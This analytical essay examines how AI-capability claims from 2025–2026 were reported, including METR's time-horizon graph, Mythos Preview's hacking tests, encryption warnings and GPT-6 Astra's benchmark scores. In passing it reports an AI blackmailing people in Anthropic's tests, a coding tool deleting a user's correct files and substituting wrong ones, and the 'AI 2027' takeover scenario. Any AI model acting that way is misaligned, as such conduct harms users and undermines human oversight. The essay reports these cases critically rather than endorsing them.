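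Sydney Von Arx, who works at METR, told MIT Technology Review that people were "reading too much into the graph", as the journalist Derek Thompson reports. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), optimists used the graph to claim that AGI was close, while people worried about AI safety used it as evidence that the apocalypse was near. Company executives changed their strategies because of it. The Star pointed out that the graph measures neither the number of jobs AI could replace nor the likelihood of an AI takeover.

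### "AI 2027"

The most detailed warning to rely on the graph was "AI 2027", a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-writers published in April 2025. In the story, AI systems become better than the best human programmers early in 2027 and take over most of the research on their successors. Superintelligence follows before the end of the year and, in one of the two endings, kills nearly everyone.

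This argument can hold even if some of the objections to the graph are correct. An AI that excelled at programming but failed at everyday tasks such as making coffee could still speed up AI research, since much of that research is done in code. The scenario is plausible only if programming ability is enough for recursive self-improvement, the process that Good described in 1965. Whether it is enough depends on how much of the research consists of well-defined tasks, and how much depends on judgement, expensive experiments and a limited supply of chips.

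The scenario's dates are less certain than its month-by-month story suggests. In November 2025 Kokotajlo said progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario, and put his own estimate at around 2030. His organisation, the AI Futures Project, also has a numerical model that predicts when AI will be able to automate coding, but METR's author points out that changing a single uncertain parameter can move the model's date from 2028 to 2050.

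That parameter controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is harder or easier than the one before. There is a good argument that the doublings will eventually speed up, because an AGI could handle a task of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. But small differences in the speedup have large effects. Suppose, for simplicity, that the first doubling after November 2025 takes 196 days and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 196 ÷ 0.10 = 1,960 days, and the horizon becomes infinite in the spring of 2031. If each doubling takes only 5 percent less time, the total is 3,920 days and the date is the summer of 2036. If the doublings don't speed up at all, the horizon never becomes infinite. METR's intervals are so wide that the existing measurements can hardly distinguish between 5 and 10 percent.

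### "Something Big Is Happening"

In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs a company that sells an AI writing assistant, published an essay on X comparing the moment to the weeks before the Covid lockdowns. It had more than 80 million views, according to The Free Press' *Are We at an AI Precipice?*. Fortune published a shorter version, *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), in which Shumer says he describes an app in plain English, leaves for four hours and returns to find it finished, "with no corrections needed". He expects people in law, finance, medicine and other professions to have the same experience soon, and warns that nothing people do on a computer is safe in the medium term.

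Fortune's version leaves out METR, but a paraphrase of the original by SeanZoR (2026), in *Something Big Is Happening*, includes Shumer's use of METR's results. Shumer extended the trend from the tasks of nearly five hours that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete to AI that works independently for days within a year, for weeks within two and on month-long projects within three. He also combined several demonstrations into one story of progress, including AI passing the bar exam in 2023 in his timeline and the blackmail in Anthropic's tests among his warnings. He then turned to AI that builds better AI, and to a scenario by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in which a country of 50 million people, all smarter than any Nobel laureate, suddenly appears in 2027.

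Shumer's arithmetic is sound. If a horizon of 4.8 hours doubles every seven months, it reaches about 16 hours (roughly two working days) after one year, 52 hours (more than a working week) after two, and 170 hours (roughly a working month) after three. But he misdescribes what the horizon measures. METR measures the length of well-defined software tasks that a model completes half the time, and an AI working alone on an arbitrary month-long project would be much more impressive.

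Gary Marcus, the critic of language models who had compared GPT-4 with a calculator, makes a similar objection in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*. He complains that Shumer did not mention the 50 percent threshold or that the benchmark covers only coding. He also quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who often writes favourably about AI but found Anthropic's coding tool sometimes perfect and sometimes maddening. It once deleted correct recordings of English sounds from her app and replaced them with AI-generated ones that were slightly wrong. Yet Marcus agrees with Shumer that people could leave the newest systems to work alone more than before.

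The most useful reply to Shumer explains why coding may be a special case. Kahn (2026), in *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers*, points out that very bad code will not run, and that developers can test the rest automatically. AI companies can use such tests to train a model on huge numbers of attempts that no person has to mark. There is no similar test for a legal strategy or a medical treatment plan. Kahn expects AI to transform office work by 2029, so his disagreement with Shumer is about full automation and how quickly it will happen.

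Kahn's argument from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, is weaker than the rest of his case. The best models had matched human experts on the benchmark, but experts agreed with each other's assessments only 71 percent of the time, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with them 66 percent of the time. Kahn infers that companies might have to accept poor work in a third of cases. However, experts can disagree about which of two good reports is better, so the disagreement makes the scores less certain without showing that a third of the work is bad.

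*"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole* accepts some of Shumer's facts but argues that his conclusions don't follow from them. He reaches those conclusions mostly by generalizing from software to everything else, and METR's own measurements of other kinds of work are the strongest reason to doubt that those kinds of work will follow on his schedule.

### Has the trend held?

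Critics have also attacked the measurements. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls the tasks contrived and the sample of people very small and biased. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range where the best models of 2025 were. Because the topics of these tasks are public, a company could raise its models' horizons, even by accident, by training them on similar problems. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus suspected that companies were already creating a lot of extra training data specifically for software, in which case progress elsewhere might be slower.

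Someone apparently on METR's staff concedes much of this in a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, calling the shortage of long tasks a "real problem" and saying that the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was already beyond METR's ability to measure accurately. The same person defends comparisons between models because all of them take the same tasks, so if the tasks happen to be easy, every model looks better than it should.

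This defence works better for the slope of the line than for any single point on it. If METR's contractors were slow by the same factor on every task, every horizon would be too long by that factor and the doubling time would not change. But an error that grows with task length would change it. One of the author's colleagues, Tom Cunningham, has pointed out that METR timed people on few of its longest tasks, so a consistent mistake in estimating how long the others take could have distorted the apparent acceleration in 2025.

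Even so, the forecast has done well so far. The March 2025 paper found a doubling every seven months, which would have multiplied the best horizon by about 2.4 in nine months, but METR's author reports that it grew about sixfold. Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon is three times Claude Opus 4.5's, and METR added it to the graph less than six months after Opus 4.5 came out. At the seven-month rate, the horizon would not quite have doubled in that time. Given METR's warning about long horizons, the exact size of the jump is uncertain, but the results show no sign of the slowdown that many sceptics expected.

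Some forecasters have therefore adopted the faster rate. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that if growth continues at the recent pace through 2027, models in early 2028 will have time horizons of about six months, which would probably be enough to speed up AI companies' own research. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the range where METR trusts its measurements.

Todd argues in *The most important graph in AI* that models that can do hour-long tasks have not already automated office work because most valuable jobs involve finding out what needs doing, coordinating with colleagues and keeping a project going for weeks. He thinks models able to complete multi-week tasks would start to change this. But length is only one of the obstacles he lists. A model could complete a three-week programming task from perfect instructions and still be bad at finding out what its colleagues want.

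### When developers use AI on their own code

A trial with working programmers comes closer to measuring economic value than a set of test tasks. In 2025 METR had experienced developers do real tasks on software they knew well, with AI tools for some tasks and without them for others. The AI models of early 2025 slowed the developers down by 19 percent, according to the summary *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. Marcus notes that the developers could imagine they had gained a lot of time when they had lost some. This is a reason to be careful with testimony like Shumer's, though he was describing much newer models and projects he had started from scratch.

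The difference between contractors and maintainers may explain much of the apparent conflict between the slowdown and the graph, on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, had a horizon of an hour. If a maintainer works 5 to 18 times faster than a contractor, a one-hour task on the graph takes the maintainer only 3 to 12 minutes. Writing instructions for the model, waiting for it and checking its code can easily take longer than that.

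Automated tests can also overstate the models' ability. METR reports that their performance dropped substantially when its researchers judged the work as a whole instead of relying on such tests. According to Kahn, many developers similarly said that AI-written code often passed basic tests but was inefficient or insecure. The tools may still be useful, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that AI wrote much of the code behind their recent models.

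The trial's result is now too old to show how much current models help or slow developers, and METR's author warns against calculating this from the graph. Doubling the time horizon does not double the amount of work a company can automate. Even if a model needs help half as often, it may fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix. He writes that to estimate the effect on speed, researchers would have to record how long people spend instructing the model, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves.

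## Warnings based on results that outsiders cannot inspect

Critics could find faults in METR's graph because METR publishes its methods and results in detail. But AI companies have also issued warnings about systems they would not release and discoveries they would not describe. A reporter covering such a warning often cannot check even the argument's first claim, that the system did the task.

An early case was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company published a small version but withheld the largest because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. The Guardian's headline was "New AI fake text generator may be too dangerous to release, say creators". OpenAI had published a few samples of the model's writing, including a news report about unicorns that speak English, and said the unicorn report was the best of ten tries.

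OpenAI released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Two recent graduates had already trained and published a model of the same size in August, so withholding the full model delayed public access to one that size by about six months at most. The outcome doesn't prove that the caution was pointless, since it is usually hard to tell which program wrote a piece of spam. But once GPT-2 was public, anyone could run it and see how often its stories stopped making sense after a few paragraphs, whereas in February readers had only the samples and OpenAI's judgement.

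### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose time horizon reached the limit of METR's tasks, and offered it only to selected organisations. According to Anthropic, the model could find serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software and write programs to exploit them. The company wanted the people who maintain that software to fix the flaws before such a model became widely available.

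The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview without publishing anything useful to an attacker. The test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version did so in 6 of 10.

Three successes show that the model can complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to show how often. By a standard statistical method, the true success rate could be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent for the first version and from 26 to 88 percent for the newer one. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still get at least six of the nine successes by chance about 18 percent of the time. A small gain in reliability at each step could also explain the difference. If all the steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need a 96.3 percent success rate at each step to finish three attempts in ten,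 and 98.4 percent to finish six.

Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms in a real one, so the tests do not show whether it could break into a well-defended company. They also did not check Anthropic's claims about flaws in real software. Still, a government body that does not sell models had confirmed that Mythos Preview could carry out a long attack, which is much better evidence than the company's word.

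In July Anthropic published results that Mythos Preview had produced in cryptography, the mathematics of keeping information secret and proving who sent it. One was an improved attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method that had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic reports that the model needed 60 hours and effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The larger versions of HAWK were still impractical to attack, according to The Hacker News (2026), and HAWK was only a candidate for a future standard.

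Anthropic had shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June. They withdrew their proposal about 17 hours after the publication, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum. Their withdrawal is strong confirmation of the result, because they had good reason to look for a mistake and weeks to find one.

### The encryption rumour of November 2026

The encryption scare later that year arose from two separate sets of discoveries, which many people confused. On 15 November an Anthropic employee sent a 283-page paper to about 20 cryptographers who were due to meet at MIT the next day, and asked them to share it only with close collaborators. CNN's *Inside the ‘horrible game of telephone’ that set off panic* describes how rumours then spread while Anthropic made no formal statement.

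Thezvi's blog post *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* traces much of the early talk to a misreading of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote on 25 November that AI companies almost certainly had undisclosed cryptographic "bombshells". The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that Aaronson wrote two days later about a coming breakthrough that would not endanger systems in use.

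On 29 November an Anthropic engineer posted a link to the nearly empty website of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which the MIT cryptographers had just formed. The same day Elon Musk replied "I've heard this from a few people" to a post about rumours that an AI company had cracked RSA-2048, an encryption system that protects much of the internet.

Anthropic published four papers the next evening, and none of them broke RSA. The main one describes a procedure for a quantum computer, which uses the physics of very small particles to do some calculations much faster than an ordinary computer. Nobody is known to have built a quantum computer large enough to break RSA, but in case someone does, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published "post-quantum" standards in 2024 to replace RSA and similar systems. The main paper is about the mathematics behind two of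 these replacements, ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems, because the new method was faster only for keys much larger than those people use. A result like this is about how quickly the number of operations needed for an attack grows with the size of the key. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old method takes 2ⁿ operations for a key of size *n* and the new one takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × *n*. The new method is far slower for a key of size 200, about equal at a size of 1,010, and increasingly faster for larger keys.

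The review group, whose 21 members came from institutions including MIT and Stanford, agreed with Anthropic about the practical effect. It estimated that the number of quantum operations needed to break today's standards this way is at least 302 digits long. If a machine had performed a billion billion operations every second since the Big Bang, its total would be only 36 digits long.

The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the group also expected other researchers to improve the attack soon. Anthropic said its long-term confidence in the type of mathematics behind the two standards had fallen.

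Freedom Bunker's *Bitcoin Hit $58K On “AI Broke Encryption” Panic* (2026) reported that bitcoin's price that afternoon was about 25 percent below its level at the start of November. Bitcoin was already falling sharply, so the rumour cannot explain the whole drop. The article's headline also stated that nothing was broken, which was true of the four papers, but it was too early to say that about encryption in general.

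### Two government statements on one day

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), the American intelligence agency that also protects government communications, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. According to an Associated Press report in Arab News, the NSA wrote that these discoveries, "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing", presented "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information".

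The NSA also issued a joint statement the same day with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, saying that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

A Reuters report, published in The Korea Times as *Big Tech sounds encryption alarm as AI fuels cryptosecurity fears*, left quantum computing out of its summary of the NSA's warning and attributed the significant threat to the companies' discoveries alone. Its reporters also said they could not reconcile the two statements or establish what was vulnerable or why.

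ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* presented the statements as a disagreement inside the government, but also quoted Steve Povolny, a researcher at the security company Exabeam, who thought the agencies were "answering different questions". Spies can copy encrypted messages today and keep them until someone finds a way to read them. If a medical record must stay secret for 20 years and a hospital needs four years to change its encryption, a decryption method found at any time in the next 24 years could expose a record sent just before the change. The threat could therefore be significant even if it is not immediate, and it could be immediate for only a few systems.

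The joint statement's vocabulary could also mislead readers. The US government now uses "super intelligence", or SI, for what most people call AI, including models already on sale. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) kept the abbreviation in its headline. A reader who knew only the older meaning might conclude that machines far beyond human ability already existed and were attacking encryption. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* avoided the problem by writing "AI".

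Late that evening a group of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Apple urged organisations to adopt post-quantum encryption "as soon as possible". Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote, "Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it." He said he had been briefed but could not give all the details. When someone asked what was vulnerable, he told them to assume it was anything that used RSA or elliptic curves, another common basis for encryption.

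Bitcoin's signatures use elliptic curves. Two days earlier the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi had tried to calm investors by saying that Anthropic's result did not affect bitcoin, but he was talking about the four papers. On 3 December bitcoin fell to a two-year low, while shares in the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks rose more than 13 percent and the quantum computing company IonQ gained more than 15 percent. These prices show what investors feared, or what they expected others to buy, but they are not evidence about the encryption, because the public had no details to judge it by. The British government said the same day that there was "no imminent risk" to everyday encryption.

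### What the companies confirmed

On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said these weaknesses had nothing to do with the four papers:

| | Anthropic's papers of 30 November | The weaknesses confirmed on 5 December |
|---|---|---|
| What they affect | The mathematics behind two newer, post-quantum standards | Some of the cryptography now protecting the internet |
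| Practical effect | None at the key sizes in use | No immediate threat to the public, according to the companies |
| What outsiders can inspect | Full papers and proofs | Nothing |

The people who had laughed at the first warning and concluded that the rumours were baseless were therefore wrong, but so were those who had announced the end of RSA. Axios used two headlines for its story that day, both fair summaries of the statement. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) presents the companies and the government as calming fears, while "AI labs confirm key encryption flaws, working with Trump admin to address" puts the danger first.

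OpenAI and Anthropic said they would move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. The move is expensive, which suggests that they believe their own warning.

On 4 December Google announced that after 15 March Chrome would show a full-page warning on sites whose security certificates rely on an elliptic curve called P-256. CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* cites an estimate that just over half of the certificates issued in November contained a P-256 key. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, was also moving away from P-256 but said it had no inside information. Its decision shows that it took the NSA seriously, but does not independently confirm the discovery. Kobeissi saw no indication that either company believed anyone could break P-256 in practice.

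### When secrecy helps and what it costs

There is a good case for withholding the details of a weakness in encryption that people are using, because replacing the encryption takes years and a published method would help attackers at once. OpenAI and Anthropic said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and reported the weaknesses promptly to the US government. They argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

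But secrecy may not last. If two companies found weaknesses separately, others might too, although OpenAI and Anthropic have not said whether they found the same ones. Even a vague warning can contain clues. Several cryptographers searched the NSA's announcement for them and pointed to P-256, which the agency had dropped from its recommendations in 2015. The companies must also protect their findings from theft, since a thief would not need to repeat the research.

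This case for secrecy applies much less to Anthropic's four papers. Anthropic may have needed two weeks for outside experts to confirm that the main result was harmless in practice, but it could have said at any point, without helping an attacker, that the result did not affect RSA.

Security teams spent a weekend preparing for an emergency that the papers did not justify. Kostas Chalkias, a co-founder of the blockchain company Mysten Labs, complained of lost sleep and money wasted on consultants. Ciaran Martin, Britain's former cybersecurity chief, criticised governments and AI companies for leaving the rumours unanswered, according to Omni's *Efter krypteringspaniken*. CNN reported that security experts worry people will eventually stop listening, and that some of these experts see the companies' warnings partly as marketing.

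Named reviewers can reduce this problem without publishing the details. Members of the review group read Anthropic's paper before its release and could answer reporters' questions about it afterwards. For the weaknesses that remain secret, the public has only the word of the companies and of government agencies that also published no evidence. A similar panel could read those findings in confidence and say how serious they are.

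Computers can do some of the checking. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that the main claims in Anthropic's paper are also available in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. A person still has to confirm that the Lean version states the same claims as the paper.

A company can also prove later that it knew something by a certain date. Before the papers came out, someone who knew the main paper's title posted its hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a text. Other people soon guessed the title and confirmed it by calculating the same code. A hash of the complete findings, with random characters added to prevent guessing, would reveal nothing until the company published the text. Readers could then check that the company had written the findings down by the date of the hash, but not whether they were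 correct.

If a company could break RSA-2048 in practice, it could prove this without revealing its method. RSA depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given, much larger number. Cryptographers have published such products as challenges, and anyone with a computer could check an answer by multiplying the two primes. This kind of proof would not work for a weakness that only lets an impractical attack use somewhat less computation, and OpenAI and Anthropic have not claimed a practical break.

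According to thezvi, the episode illustrates that AI will discover things and gain abilities that nobody expected. The HAWK attack and the four papers support at least part of this claim, because they were new to the field and experts can examine them. The secret findings should count for less until someone outside the companies and the government can assess them.

Even the published successes come without a success rate. A model that broke one of the three systems it tried would be far more alarming than a model that broke one of three hundred. The review group asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had not been broken, and how much effort they had spent on each.

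## GPT-6 Astra and the claim that general intelligence had arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, ended a closed press briefing that day with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", which VentureBeat used in the headline of its report (Franzen, 2026). Reporters could check the claim that general intelligence had arrived more easily than the encryption warnings, because an outside organisation had measured the best-known evidence for it, a score of 99.9 percent on a set of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3.

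### A game without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar pictures, so general knowledge doesn't help much either. The first level is easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned.

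The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many moves it takes. If people typically need *h* moves for a level and the AI needs *a*, the AI's score for that level is (*h*/*a*)². An AI that takes twice as many moves as people scores 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 percent. Unfinished levels score zero. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15.

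A score of 62.7 percent therefore doesn't mean a model solved 62.7 percent of the games. A model that finished every level but always took 26 percent more moves than people would score about 63 percent. So would a model that matched people on most levels but often failed the last one.

ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100 percent of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished it. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reported that human testers "solve essentially all of these environments", which exaggerates how well a typical tester did. The human number of moves is also a median of only those who finished the level. Like GPT-4's rank on the bar exam, this figure depends on who is counted, but here leaving out those who did not finish makes the comparison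 harder for the machine.

### One model, two scores

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It shows the model each new screen, passes on the model's move and determines how much earlier work the model can still use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's results with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations so that Astra could keep using them.

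| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Memory affected Astra's performance much more than reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Astra did far better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning effort.

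ARC Prize calls the Standard harness the "apples-to-apples" comparison because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, while the adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. That is a good reason to use the Standard score to compare Astra with rival models, but a weaker one for comparing it with people, because under the Standard harness Astra lost its train of thought after every move and the human players did not.

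OpenAI had already complained about this in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, finished all six levels of one game with retained reasoning and condensed conversations. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of that game.

ARC Prize had reason to distrust harnesses, though. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero without a harness and 97.1 percent with one that Duke University researchers had built around a few of the public games. In another game, it scored zero with or without the harness. Some of the intelligence behind the 97.1 percent score therefore came from the researchers. Astra's adapter, as ARC Prize describes it, supplies memory rather than game strategies, and it helped on almost all of the private games. ARC Prize now reports scores both with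 and without a harness.

### The number that reached the headlines

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported the 99.9 percent score. Many outlets compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which admits that its own launch coverage did the same. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7 percent. The fair comparison was between those two scores, which still showed an eightfold rise.

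The Next Web's headline overcorrects. If OpenAI's settings tripled Sol's score of 7.8 percent, Sol would still reach only about 23 percent, so most of the gap between Sol's score and 99.9 percent must come from the model. Buntz (2026) had published a more accurate headline on launch day, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, which gives both results.

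Brockman was more tentative about AGI than his closing words at the briefing suggested. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes him predicting that people would look back and date AGI to about this time, and adding, "I think it might be about this model". Business Standard noted that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. ARC Prize wrote of Astra, "we are not claiming that it is AGI", explaining that the benchmark's games are small, closed worlds with fixed rules. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, had praised Astra in OpenAI's announcement for "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", but a headline could easily omit "on the benchmark". Within days, Gary Marcus disputed the claim that AGI had arrived.

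The disagreement was partly about what AGI means. ARC Prize defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which a score on a puzzle game cannot show. In late October, EconoTimes (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had published no result for Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of professional tasks. Astra scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, a test of whether a model can carry out a multi-step workflow, and that score is hard to reconcile with doing most jobs better than people.

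### How far the scores had moved

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 percent. A model that finished only the easy first level of every five-level game, as efficiently as people, would have scored 6.7 percent, so the leading models could do almost nothing in these games. Less than six months later, the comparable score was 62.7 percent.

Sceptics had relied heavily on the earlier failures. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on these puzzles, interpreted results from a preview version as showing that AI systems lacked "the autonomous learning capabilities central to human intelligence". ARC Prize itself had expected even an AI that solved the games to need many more moves than people. With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. Anyone who cited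 these games as something language models could not do should now rate such systems as more capable than they did before.

How much Astra's results show depends partly on how it learned to play. ARC Prize believes that developers, perhaps unintentionally, trained models on huge numbers of puzzles resembling those in its two earlier benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the numbers. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes this kind of preparation harder, but ARC Prize's report on Astra does not rule it out.

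Astra also did not match people on every measure of efficiency, since it cost more per game. The run in which it scored 99.9 percent cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they solved it.

### A proof from an unreleased model

Five days after the launch, OpenAI announced that a more capable, unreleased model had produced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly could reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each. Mathematicians had solved only one of them.

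OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a vortex that spirals inward, stretches and speeds up without limit. The fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force drives it. The official problem statement allows such a force, but the result does not settle whether the same thing can happen without one.

OpenAI had assigned groups of AI agents to all six open problems. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). When some agents solved a simpler problem about fluids without friction, OpenAI's researchers moved others to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution and passed useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the effort began. OpenAI disclosed how many of the prize problems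 it had tried, but it abandoned the other five too early to count as clear failures.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were already close to a proof. They had worked on related problems for nearly a year and had put their drafts into OpenAI's programming tool Codex. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster's complaint that he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions and got no answer. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products improved its models. If it did, this would be another kind of contamination, which would diminish the model's achievement but not affect whether the proof is correct.

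The press had to report the result quickly. In *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, Stan (2026) complained that OpenAI had announced it on a call with reporters. The company then published a paper and a version in the proof-checking language Lean. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) is unqualified, but the article adds "If the result holds up to further scrutiny". The Clay institute, by contrast, requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance before it considers a prize, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*, which also reports that OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

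### What the computer checked

When Lean accepts a proof, it confirms only the statement written at the top of the file. A person still has to check that this statement matches the real problem and that the written paper makes the same argument as the code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that in October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper makes a different argument from the code. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The error is therefore mainly a problem for people trying to understand the result.

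On 29 October, leading mathematicians met at the Royal Society in London to discuss the future of their field. According to Hindustan Times, many of them criticised AI companies for flooding the field with nearly impenetrable papers and keeping the details of some of their models' new results secret. Mathematicians said the secrecy made needless errors more likely and could create an illusion of progress.

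Three days before the meeting, OpenAI had announced three more results. It released its model's work on two of them, a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in geometry and a disproof of a widely held assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems. It withheld the third, a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. A committee of five physicists accepted that proof on 10 November. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the committee had checked that the Lean code stated the right problem, but wrote that "we do not claim to fully understand" the full proof.

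The proof covers only half of the Millennium Prize problem about Yang–Mills theory. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official description of the problem, called the proof a very important milestone. It builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. He guessed that the other half was "pretty far off", because nobody has done the preparatory work for it. If he is right, the proof shows that the model has an enormous capacity for carrying out a difficult plan, but it is weaker evidence that the model can solve such a problem without one.

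Anthropic's model Claude also had successes in November. Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, about how prime numbers thin out, and he and Buckmaster claimed the Navier–Stokes result without an outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that specialists in computer-checked mathematics had certified the Riemann proof. However, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* reported that nobody outside the teams had yet reported confirming that either proof addressed the real problem. The new Navier–Stokes proof also depended on an unreleased numerical certificate. James Maynard of Oxford was nonetheless 98 or 99 percent certain that the Riemann proof was correct.

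### Work that no computer can mark

A reliable checker makes an unreliable system much more useful. If a system produced a correct proof once in a thousand independent attempts, 10,000 attempts would have a better than 99.99 percent chance of producing at least one correct proof, which Lean could identify. A company that asked the same system for a merger strategy would get roughly 999 bad strategies for every good one and have no program to identify the good one.

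According to ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark, reasoning models can automate any field if they know enough about it and get exact feedback on their answers. Kahn had made the same point about code. Mathematics with Lean meets both conditions. The games fit less well because Astra had to discover the goal for itself, although finishing a level confirmed that it had succeeded. Employees often have to work out what a client wants without any such confirmation.

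The evidence from work that is harder to check is much weaker. In OpenAI's announcement, Niko Grupen of Harvey, which sells legal AI, said that Astra approached legal work "the way a discerning lawyer does", but nobody had published a controlled trial with his statement. OSWorld 2.0 tests how well a model operates a computer, though even its answers can be marked. Astra scored 72.6 percent on it, up from Sol's 65.7, a modest gain compared with the one on the games.

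A system that excelled only at work with clear answers could still be dangerous, because an attempt to break into a computer either succeeds or fails. According to OpenAI, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and was the first model to cross the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack abilities.

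## The extinction warnings of September 2026

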